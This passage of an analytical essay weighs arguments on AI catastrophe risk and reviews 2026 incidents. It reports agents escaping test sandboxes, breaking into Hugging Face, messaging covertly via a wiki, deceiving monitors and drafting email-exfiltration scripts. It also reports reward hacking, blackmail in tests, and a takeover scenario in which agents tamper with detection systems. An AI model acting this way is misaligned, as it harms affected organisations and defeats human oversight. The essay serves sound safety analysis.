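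The post also argues that instruction-following may generalise far enough by default. Its author challenged Anthropic's Claude with awkward ethical dilemmas and got answers much like those a trustworthy person would give. If developers could build a system as trustworthy as the best people, they might run 10,000 copies at ten times human speed to work out how to align a smarter one.

The author also describes a less demanding plan. Developers start with a system that reliably follows instructions on research tasks that would take an expert a year. They then ask it to build a system they can trust with two-year tasks, and so on. No system has to align one vastly more intelligent than itself, and no system's options suddenly expand.

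Yudkowsky and Soares reject such plans in their book. They argue that an AI able to solve the alignment problem would have to be more capable than humanity's geniuses, and that nobody could trust it until the problem was solved. The post's author asks why a thousand copies of a trustworthy researcher would suddenly want to take over. The author also sees no strong reason why a system trained to follow instructions on year-long tasks would disobey them on similar tasks.

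One commenter objected that the plan assumes a solution to alignment. Claude still cheated on hour-long programming tasks, where an automatic check can reveal that it altered the tests. No such check can show whether a change to an AI system makes it more obedient or better at escaping oversight. An AI system could produce alignment research that convinces the graders but is wrong. The author answered that a slightly weaker AI system would supervise each new one, so people need to align only the first, which needn't be much smarter than they are.

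This makes the problem smaller, but a fault in the first system could pass to its successors. If each handover had an independent 95% chance of preserving alignment, ten in a row would have about a 60% chance. The author hopes that each system will instead correct some of its predecessor's faults, but concedes that it isn't obvious how hard it would be to start this process. The reply is a good objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty, but its author still considers AI takeover plausible.

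### When cheating spreads

Part of this dispute can be tested by experiment, because training already produces a well-known fault called reward hacking, in which a system earns reward by cheating, for instance by tampering with the tests that check a program. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute MIRI, reports that current AI agents often cheat, sometimes while mentioning in their written reasoning that they were told not to. Cheating is mostly a nuisance if it stays confined to tests, but it is much more worrying if learning to cheat makes a system worse in other ways.

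Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied this in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model the size of the company's Opus models in 80 of Anthropic's own training environments they knew were open to cheating. They consider this setup a plausible stand-in for what might happen if the company hadn't worked hard to prevent reward hacking.

The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it also broke out of its restricted environment, stole login credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. To satisfy a grader, it gave advice on making biological weapons. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

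Yet Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests that had no obvious grader and no chance to earn reward by misbehaving. Qi and colleagues also found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the task at hand. Training had made it willing to do serious harm to complete a task, but apparently hadn't given it a lasting desire for power.

Cheating doesn't always spread like this. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated an Anthropic experiment with four openly available models. They gave the models programming problems that could be passed with any of three tricks, such as making the program quit before the tests ran. In one version, they described the tricks and asked the models not to use them. All four learned to cheat under most settings. In another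 version, the models learned of the tricks only from about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts, and two of the four learned to cheat.

The wider misbehaviour varied between tests. One of the worst models framed a colleague in 65% of trials of one test but gave misaligned answers to only 5.5% of questions about alignment, and its average across the tests was 12.8%. In a variant that combined the two versions, the largest model became less misaligned. Golechha and colleagues don't know why their results were less consistent than Anthropic's, though they suspect that model size may matter.

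Learned cheating can cause broad misalignment, but it doesn't do so reliably. The most worrying part for alignment by default is that the cause was ordinary. Hacker-Opus learned from flawed training tasks of a kind that companies find hard to eliminate, and nobody rewarded it for attacking other companies.

### When good behaviour spreads

Careful training can also improve behaviour in situations very different from the training examples. In 2025, Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to prevent this. They mainly tested Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of trials across three scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

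Training the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI system resisted a similar temptation reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the system reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

In the most effective training data, which looked much less like the test, a user described an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. This data worked as well as a set of temptation scenarios 28 times as large, and the model also did better in a broader audit. In another experiment, the researchers used fictional stories about admirable AI systems and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. Improvements from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

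These results fit the optimistic view well. The model seems to have already had a usable concept of good conduct, and a fairly small amount of well-chosen data strengthened it. But the researchers had to discover the fault and try many kinds of data, so the success wasn't quite "by default". They also found that training on near-copies of a test could hide a problem. After such training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost stopped blackmailing, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did.

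If repairs like these require skilled researchers, AI systems might be able to do the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known faults, including deception, flattery and power-seeking. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes, and received a score. They couldn't copy behaviour from a stronger model, and they never saw the test questions.

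The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

For example, a model that goes from 40% honest answers to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. Each fault had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean (multiplying *n* results together and taking the *n*th root), so a method that made no progress on any one test scored zero overall.

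The best methods reduced all ten faults, even on an extra test that the agents didn't know about, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight human researchers had proposed methods for seven of the faults. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea for each. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts. The repairs were also incomplete. In two runs on flattery, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

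In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This result modestly supports the plan to have each AI system help align the next.

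Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, usually when an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of the methods they reported came from cheating. They chose faults for which good tests already existed and didn't check whether the repairs would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Much alignment research has no such tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI systems doing this research could produce a convincing case for a new system's safety that contains serious errors. People and other AI systems might miss these errors. Developers would then wrongly believe the new system was safe, even if no AI system had tried to deceive anyone.

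### What good behaviour in tests can show

AI companies publish findings in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to Anthropic, its earlier cards described Claude Fable 5 making excuses for price-fixing in a simulated business, although it had called the practice unethical. They also described Claude Mythos Preview recklessly searching a computer for users' login details. Anthropic reviewed these findings after its models had broken into real computer systems, and admitted that its pre-release tests hadn't revealed misalignment that severe.

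It then built a simulation based on the case that worried it most. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. One of the underlying faults, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing, had also become less common over successive models. Optimists expect this kind of improvement between versions, but 30% is still a high rate. The rate is also hard to interpret, because the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

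Tests can give an upper bound on how often a system fails, but only in situations like those tested. If a system behaves well in *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 3/*n* of such situations. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.03%, which still allows up to 300 failures in a million uses.

A good result is also weak evidence if a misaligned system would probably have achieved it too. Suppose someone thinks a new system has a 40% chance of being misaligned. An aligned system would pass a set of tests 95% of the time, and a misaligned one only 10% of the time. If the system passes, the probability that it is misaligned falls to about 7%:

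(0.4 × 0.1) ÷ (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.95) = 0.066

But if a misaligned system would pass 80% of the time, the probability falls only to 36%. This is a practical problem, since Hacker-Opus looked aligned in ordinary tests, while tests that gave it a grader to satisfy revealed its misalignment.

The problem gets worse with systems far more capable than today's. They may recognise tests more easily, and they will have options that no test can safely include. Some of the good behaviour of present models occurs in situations where they have little to gain from behaving badly, so their record is weak evidence of how a system that could overpower everyone would behave.

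Present evidence is more likely to apply to future models if each model is only slightly more capable than the last and companies extend its powers slowly. Tests will then resemble real use, and the previous model's behaviour will be a reasonable guide. Someone who expects this might lower Carlsmith's 40% for Alignment Difficulty to 25%, which would bring his total from 5.1% to 3.2%. There is less reason to lower the 40% if companies seem likely to hand over control before they understand the last model's failures.

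## Whether misaligned systems would be caught or stopped

An AI system that seeks power may fail to get it. Misaligned systems might lose a contest with humanity even if they were more intelligent than any person. Weaker systems might also try first and fail, and people could learn from those attempts how to stop stronger ones. Both objections mainly lower the probability of Carlsmith's Disempowerment premise. The first serious test of both came in 2026, when AI agents broke into real companies' computers.

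### How much power intelligence brings

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war between humanity and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. Grace doubts that intelligence alone gives such an advantage. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes his power to what millions of people discovered and passed on, and to the banks and communications that let him deal with them. An AI system only as clever as a person, without these connections, would be in Alice's position.

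If inventing a new weapon takes a society, a single AI system slightly smarter than any person probably couldn't invent a better one in secret. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his intelligence, worked on it.

An AI system would also need things that people can refuse to give it, such as legal rights, money and positions of authority. Grace expects that AI systems' earnings will usually go to their owners. People may avoid giving important work to a system whose values they can't check, even if it does the work well.

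She argues from everyday life that cleverness is a fairly modest advantage. Elephants are cleverer than gnats but don't rule them, and people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. She also thinks the standard argument would wrongly predict catastrophe if applied to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from the public's, can do things no individual can, and seek power. This causes real problems, but people mostly keep them under control.

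These are good reasons to doubt that one system slightly better than a person could take over the world in a week, but they are less reassuring about large numbers of systems. A company that has trained one system can run as many copies as its computers allow, and a hundred thousand copies would be a workforce the size of the Manhattan Project. Grace says the total amount of AI work matters, since systems that were together slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over, but ones as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could.

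She also guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating, the two abilities she thinks explain most of humanity's success. If she is right that power comes mainly from these abilities, the main danger is a large, well-organised group of AI systems. The comparison with corporations is less helpful here, because corporations are made up of people, who can refuse an order or call the police.

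### Rivals, defenders and willing handovers

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarised interviews with several optimists about AI from the same AI Impacts series as Hanson's. One of them, Adam Gleave, doubted that anyone would build a system capable enough to fight all of humanity while starting with no resources or legal protections. Kraus adds that by then there could easily be billions of other capable AI agents, many of which, like many people, might want to stop any single system from taking over.

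Kraus also goes through the fictional takeover in Yudkowsky and Soares's book and finds many points where people could have made it harder. For example, AI companies could have protected the system's files better, laboratories could have made it harder to start a pandemic, and cheap AI models could have reviewed the system's memory and messages for signs of a plot.

Grace also argues that if people always have tools nearly as good as the latest agents, the agents may never get far ahead. An AI system that makes art would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist with an image generator in late 2022. A commenter on her post replies that if AI is better than a person, two AI systems working together will outperform a person working with one AI system. Grace thinks the awkwardness of using a tool matters little in a large, important task, just as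 it is worth getting out a calculator before a big financial decision. That is plausible for research that takes months, but she concedes that agents have an advantage when events move quickly, as in a cyberattack.

Yudkowsky and Soares think rival systems wouldn't help, because people wouldn't know how to align those either, and the systems could cooperate with one another and leave humans out. Kraus replies that alignment may be easier than they think and might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. The protection rivals offer depends on how different they are, since a thousand copies of one model probably share its faults and so would be bad at guarding against each other.

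AI systems might also gain control without using force. Grace imagines a world where AI systems can't own property or vote, but speak so movingly about their own oppression that people are constantly at risk of handing them power. Less dramatically, companies and governments might delegate more and more work to AI because it does the work cheaply and well. Grace is right that people decide what AI systems are allowed to do, but a company that holds back may lose business to one that doesn't, so people have reasons to give up this control a little at a time.

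### Why failures might come early

Garfinkel expects gradual progress to bring small failures before large ones. The usual reply is that a misaligned system will hide its aims until it can succeed and then act on them, which Bostrom called a "treacherous turn".

In his interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel argued that the first attempts at deception would probably fail, or succeed without doing catastrophic harm. He gave the example of children, who lie a lot even though they often get caught, and who probably get better at it with practice. Lempel suggested that AI systems might not start lying until they were good enough to get away with it. Garfinkel replied that even if they got away with 90% of their lies, so many systems would be in use that people would catch some of the lies.

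If people catch each lie with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, the chance that they catch at least one of *n* lies is:

1 − 0.9^n

If each lie had a 10% chance of being caught, the chance of catching at least one would be 88% for 20 lies and 99.5% for 50. But a system that understood its situation might lie only when the risk was very low. At a risk of one in a thousand per lie, the chance of catching at least one of a hundred lies would be only about 10%. Garfinkel's argument therefore depends on a period in which AI systems try to deceive people but are bad at judging when they will succeed. Children go through such a period, which is some reason to expect one in AI. He accepted that the argument is weaker if capabilities jump, because there would be less time and fewer systems in which to notice the problem.

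Garfinkel also objected that the idea of a treacherous turn explains only why tests might not expose a system that wants to destroy the world, not why anyone would have built one. This is true, but people who worry about treacherous turns have separate reasons to expect misaligned goals.

Researchers could notice a problem without solving it. Shah was optimistic mainly because he expected researchers to see problems in advance and fix them, since nobody wants to build misaligned AI. He thought his disagreement with pessimists was probably about whether researchers would solve the problems or apply a "bandaid" that fails on more capable systems. A reader of his summary replied that machine learning has a strong culture of trying random fixes until something seems to work.

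Yudkowsky and Soares expect little from public alarm because they think humanity responds badly to shocks. Kraus thinks this is too sweeping. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, a company does no real safety testing on a system that can solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics, and nobody suspects AI of causing the plague that follows. Kraus doubts that the world would be so unprepared by the time such a system existed.

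Early warnings prevent a catastrophe only if they come, people recognise them, and the response is good enough:

P(prevented) = P(warning) × P(recognised if warned) × P(adequate response if recognised)

If these three probabilities were 95%, 80% and 50%, warnings would prevent 38% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, and a 10% risk would fall to about 6%.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software. It had tried to keep the agents off the internet and separate from one another, but they found ways around both restrictions. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

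OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigate. One of them, Cotra (2026), describes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* how much worse the incident was than she had expected. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 worked together on the attack. The agents already had a way to get the test answers by cheating, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had done it. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them fool the scorer, whereas Cotra had assumed they wanted the answers.

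Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something useful. In about 7% of the transcripts that Cotra and her colleagues studied, an agent pretended to do one thing while doing another. Most of these attempts looked like small experiments and were fairly obvious.

The immediate harm was limited, though Booth (2026) notes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that by late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 other organisations that its models might have bypassed their security, disrupted their services or otherwise affected their websites.

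Other companies had similar problems. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Meta and Google also acknowledged unauthorised access by their models. These three companies blamed test environments mistakenly left connected to the internet, whereas OpenAI's agents had worked around their restrictions.

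Some critics thought people were reading too much into the July attack. In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, written soon after OpenAI's first disclosure, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, wrote that the company had switched off some of the usual safeguards for the test. He also found some comfort in that the system was only trying to cheat on a test and hadn't invented a goal of its own. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected to words such as "rogue". Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes her as saying that people were confusing autonomy with a faulty reward on an assigned task.

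Later research supports part of Khlaaf's explanation. Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors studied how OpenAI's test awarded marks. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, an agent that couldn't solve a problem got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or OpenAI caught it cheating, so it had nothing to lose by cheating.

But a faulty reward is a common cause of misalignment, so finding one doesn't rule misalignment out. The agents competently pursued an objective their developers didn't intend, which fits Carlsmith's definition. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first treated the attack mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. None of this shows that the models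 wanted lasting power.

### Defence and cooperation in practice

The attack somewhat supports the view that defenders can stop misaligned systems. Hugging Face's security team and its own AI agents detected the break-in, and the company announced it on July 16, before anyone there knew who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems only on July 19, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. An alert target with AI tools did better than the developer that was supposed to supervise the agents. However, this was a fairly easy case because the agents were trying to pass a test, not to keep control of what they had broken into.

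The evidence on whether rival systems would check one another is more worrying. Hundreds of agents cooperated instead, sometimes to their own detriment, which shows that having many agents isn't a protection in itself. But they were all OpenAI's agents working on the same kind of task, so this doesn't show that systems from different companies would cooperate when their goals conflict.

Kraus's proposal to have AI models monitor other AI models also had problems in practice. METR analysed the records using models similar to those in the attack, and the attackers' reasoning often persuaded them. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Better monitors may be possible, but developers can't assume that one model will recognise misleading reasoning from another.

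The agents had also gained control of some of OpenAI's own infrastructure. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that METR and Redwood couldn't assess this because it happened outside the period for which OpenAI gave them data. This breach may matter more than the attack on Hugging Face, because a misaligned system inside an AI company could influence its successors.

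In Cotra's account of how that might happen, agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and tamper with the systems meant to detect it. They then recruit newer and more capable models, while the company hands more of its work to them. Eventually they control how the company builds AI, and by then governments and armed forces may depend on the company's systems. People give the agents most of their power in this scenario, which answers Gleave's point that AI starts from a poor position.

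In August 2026, Cotra thought leading agents would probably be able to set up such an operation within six months. She also wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the July attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. That is an impression of how quickly behaviour is getting worse, not a probability. Her scenario makes takeover easier to picture, but the evidence so far is about its beginning, and the later steps are much harder. The agents would have to stay hidden for a long time, keep several generations of models on their side, and avoid the kind of mistake that led to their discovery in July.

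### Whether people recognised the warnings

Warnings came, and they were the kind Garfinkel had predicted. The deception was clumsy, people discovered it, and the harm was far from catastrophic. Christiano had said in his interview for the same series as Shah's that a non-catastrophic treacherous turn might make him more worried. The July attack wasn't a clear example of a treacherous turn, because the agents hadn't spent months earning people's trust before turning on them. The agents were also trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from human investigators.

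Cotra takes less comfort from this. She thinks the agents could easily have concentrated on fooling people, and that future ones may hide what they do better, so there may never be another warning as clear. Developers could accidentally make this worse if they penalise only the cheating they notice, because training may then reward agents for cheating undetected.

People were much slower to recognise the warnings than Garfinkel's argument suggests. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late May OpenAI saw models escaping from their test environment and let the test continue. Agents were also using an obscure German wiki as a message board that month. Outside researchers found about 18,000 of their messages there after the July attack became public.

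The agents' messages overloaded a piece of OpenAI's internal software until it stopped working. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that this led to a security investigation and tighter restrictions, but OpenAI still didn't understand the scale of the problem.

*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a summary of a New York Times report about emails in which at least two employees told senior executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. If that account is right, the problem was that executives put the release schedule ahead of the employees' warnings, not that the models were too clever for anyone to notice.

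This helps to separate whether someone inside a company sees a fault from whether the company treats it as a danger, which may happen much later. The early-warning argument tends to merge these two questions. In the illustrative figures above, the events of 2026 might raise the probability of a warning from 95% to nearly 100%, which alone would raise the share of catastrophes prevented only from 38% to 40%. If the missed signals also lower the probability of recognition from 80% to 60%, the share falls to 30%, so a year with many warnings can be a reason to worry more.

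Once the Hugging Face attack had been in the news, recognizing it was no longer the difficulty. OpenAI called it a "warning shot for us and the world" and admitted that early signs could have triggered a faster response.

### Whether the response was adequate

The companies' first responses delayed their work and probably cost them money. OpenAI paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning it was using to prepare its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It also promised to isolate its tests better, restrict internet access and use more computing power to monitor agents' written reasoning. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

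Despite these measures, on September 20 an OpenAI agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run, and by September 25 it had announced a pause in all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). This was a stronger response than in May, when the company let a test continue after a similar escape.

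OpenAI also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is some of the best evidence for Shah's view that developers don't want to release misaligned AI. But OpenAI and Anthropic had been releasing their most advanced models less than two months after the July attack became public. Grace's hope that distrust would keep AI systems out of important work looks too optimistic, at least while the systems are this useful.

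It is much less clear that anyone has fixed the cause. One reader of Cotra's post asked why OpenAI hadn't run its tests on disconnected computers. That would have protected Hugging Face, but agents need connections to do much of the work companies want from them. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

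METR wants independent investigators to determine whether particular training runs taught the models to misbehave, and whether a company's planned remedies would address the problem. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* says a full investigation could take weeks or months. METR and Redwood had six days at OpenAI, and the company let them examine only one week of the agents' activity.

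A later incident shows how hard the repairs may be. On November 18, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspected, but wasn't sure, that the behaviour came from training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. If so, a safety measure had created a new fault. But the company found the fault before it did any harm, which is how gradual correction is meant to work.

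Governments have done less. On September 29, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). Outside auditors could help with failures like the one at OpenAI, where people who saw the danger lacked the authority to stop the tests. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it is weakest where it conflicts with a company's commercial interests.

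Members of Congress have proposed binding rules, such as the AI Kill Switch Act, which would provide for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most advanced models, takes effect in January 2027, but the state finalised it before the July attack. Constantin reports that Europe's rules may not cover the model that OpenAI mainly blames, which the company used only for internal research. Two weeks after the attack, the European Union brought in a law postponing its requirements for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028.

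The companies' response was serious but incomplete, and the public response is so far inadequate for anything much worse than the July attack. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman who supports the bills, said he couldn't be sure the attack was the first of its kind, because companies didn't have to report such incidents.

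## Why the objections together leave more than a negligible risk

In his interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel compared his doubts about the classic argument for AI catastrophe to finding faults in a mathematical proof. A reader might reject one of the proof's assumptions and find steps missing elsewhere. The proof then fails to establish the theorem, but the theorem may still be true, and someone might be able to prove it without that assumption or supply the missing steps. His doubts likewise show that nobody has a rigorous argument for a large risk, but they don't show that there is no risk.

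Garfinkel's doubts still lowered the probability he gave to an existential catastrophe from AI safety failures, by his account roughly tenfold. Answering readers' questions after the interview came out, he put the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe in the next century at between 0.1% and 1%, so he had presumably started between 1% and 10%.

If a flawed argument was someone's only reason for a belief, they should go back to the probability they would have given without it, which might be tiny. But Garfinkel had a reason for concern besides Bostrom's argument. AI systems already have known safety problems, future systems will probably be extremely powerful, and the danger may grow with their power. He thought most of his concern now came from this, and that losing whatever was left of Bostrom's argument wouldn't change his views much. This reasoning is too vague to show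 whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%, but a critic who wants to call the risk negligible has to answer both it and Bostrom's argument.

### How several objections combine

Suppose someone starts with a 40% probability of catastrophe and accepts three objections, each of which halves the probability of a different premise. Their estimate falls to 20%, then 10%, then 5%. Getting from 40% to below 0.1% would take nine halvings, and Carlsmith's argument has only six premises. Stronger objections could bring the estimate that low, but if they reduced all six premises equally, they would have to cut the probability of each by about 63%.

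Doubt about the objections leaves some risk too. Suppose someone is 80% sure that a particular objection is decisive, and thinks the risk would be 20% if it failed. Their total is:

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

To lower their estimate of the risk from 4% to 0.1%, someone would have to be 99.5% sure of the objection. Garfinkel wrote in a set of slides that people who had only recently noticed problems with the classic arguments should worry about their ability to assess new arguments. They should also worry about their ability to assess new objections.

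A second decisive objection lowers the risk further only if it could succeed where the first one fails. If the risk would be 20% without either objection, and someone is 80% sure of each of two unrelated objections, the remaining risk is 0.8%. But the objections that machines can't be intelligent and that they can't have goals might both depend on the same theory about what is special about living brains. Both would then fail if the theory is wrong, so the second objection wouldn't reduce the 4% risk left by the first.

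Partial objections can overlap in the same way. Take the person who started at 40%, and suppose they are now only 80% sure that each of their three objections is sound. On average, each objection multiplies the risk by 0.6:

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6

If the objections are independent, the total risk falls to 8.6%. If all three depend on the same assumption, so that they are either all right or all wrong, there is an 80% chance that the risk is 5% and a 20% chance that it is still 40%, which makes the total 12%.

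Many of the objections in this debate assume that progress will be gradual. Gradual progress is a reason to expect small failures before large ones, tests that resemble real use, and rivals capable enough to resist a system that misbehaves. Someone who lowers the probability of a different premise for each of these expectations should check how much of the total reduction would remain if progress were faster than assumed.

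### More than one route to catastrophe

An objection to one story about how AI might cause a catastrophe may have no bearing on another. If there are five independent routes, each with a 2% probability, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − 0.98^5 = 0.096

A critic who completely refutes one of the five reduces the total only from 9.6% to 7.8%.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, lists several routes to catastrophe that are easy to leave out of a story about misaligned AI taking over. Someone could use an obedient system to commit an atrocity. A single power-seeking system might hold humanity hostage with a weapon that nobody can defend against, even if nearly all other systems were aligned. People could also lose power gradually, or give up much of what they value to keep up with competitors. There may also be routes that nobody has thought of. Misuse of an obedient system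 isn't misalignment, so it counts toward an estimate of all AI catastrophes but not toward one like Carlsmith's.

Real routes are unlikely to be independent, because careless companies and weak governments would make most of them more likely. In the extreme case, all five would happen in the same 2% of possible futures, and the total probability would be 2% instead of 9.6%.

When premises go together, the effect is the opposite. Suppose two premises are each 50% likely and both have to be true for a catastrophe. If they are independent, the probability of both is 25%. But suppose there is an even chance that society handles AI carelessly, in which case each premise is 90% likely, and an even chance that it handles AI carefully, in which case each is 10% likely. Each premise is still 50% likely overall, but the probability of both is now:

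0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41

Learning that one premise is true makes it likely that society is careless, which raises the probability of the other premise from 50% to 82%. Multiplying conditional probabilities, as Carlsmith does, gives the right answer in such cases only if the person estimating them remembers to use the higher figure.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks people usually don't remember. He coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for making almost anything look improbable by dividing it into steps. In his main example, the forecaster Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to become the Republican candidate in 2016, and Trump got through all of them.

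The blogger jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky on why multiplying the probabilities of many stages can give too low a total. Yudkowsky says people fail to imagine how much they would have learned by the time they reached a later stage. Anyone who had watched Trump win primaries until March, for example, would have concluded that he was a stronger candidate than they had thought and raised his chances for later months. People also forget that there may be other ways to reach the same outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, which Carlsmith worried about too, so enough stages will bring any total close to zero.

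In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares worries that Carlsmith's 5% estimate mostly reflects the method used to reach it. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give each step of an argument a probability of around 50%, so an argument with *n* steps will come out at about 1 in 2^*n*, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two.

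Soares's own figures show how hard the effect is to avoid. Even though he was on guard against the fallacy, he got 77% when he divided the argument into three steps and about 69% when he divided it into six, and he thought both were too low. But the difference is small compared with his disagreement with Carlsmith, so the number of steps can't explain most of it. The main reason is that Soares considered each step far more likely than Carlsmith did.

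Carlsmith replied that some claims do require several things to happen. Suppose someone wins the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, is struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Anyone estimating the chance of this would get a much worse answer if they refused to multiply the probabilities. The skill is in splitting an argument into claims that are really separate. He thought the argument about AI needed at least three: that advanced AI will arrive, that alignment is a real problem, and that people will fail to solve it. He also saw no obvious reason why the difficulty of alignment should depend on when AI arrives.

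He accepted that a fast takeoff or a generally incompetent civilisation could make several premises true together. But he doubted that his premises left out much of the risk from power-seeking AI. The main omissions he could think of were dangerous systems that people build without strong incentives, and an alignment problem that is easy but that people still get wrong. He didn't think such cases made up anything near half of the risk.

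Soares also applied the method to survival. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy and the research culture is competent. Modest-sounding probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions give a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares stressed that these weren't his own numbers. He wanted to show that the same cautious habit can favour either conclusion, depending on whether survival or catastrophe is the outcome that requires several conditions to hold.

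Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive even if not all three conditions held. If survival were certain with all three and 50% likely otherwise, its overall probability would be about 61%. This is a good answer, but catastrophe might not require all of his own premises either, which is why he called his 5% a lower bound.

Yudkowsky had cited one of jefftk's estimates, about cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later), as an especially bad case of the fallacy. Jefftk replied that his figures were already conditional, that he knew of no other promising way for cryonics to work, and that he had wanted it to work. He also pointed out that businesses often estimate how many potential customers will buy something by multiplying the share who complete each step, and that this works much better than guessing the final number directly.

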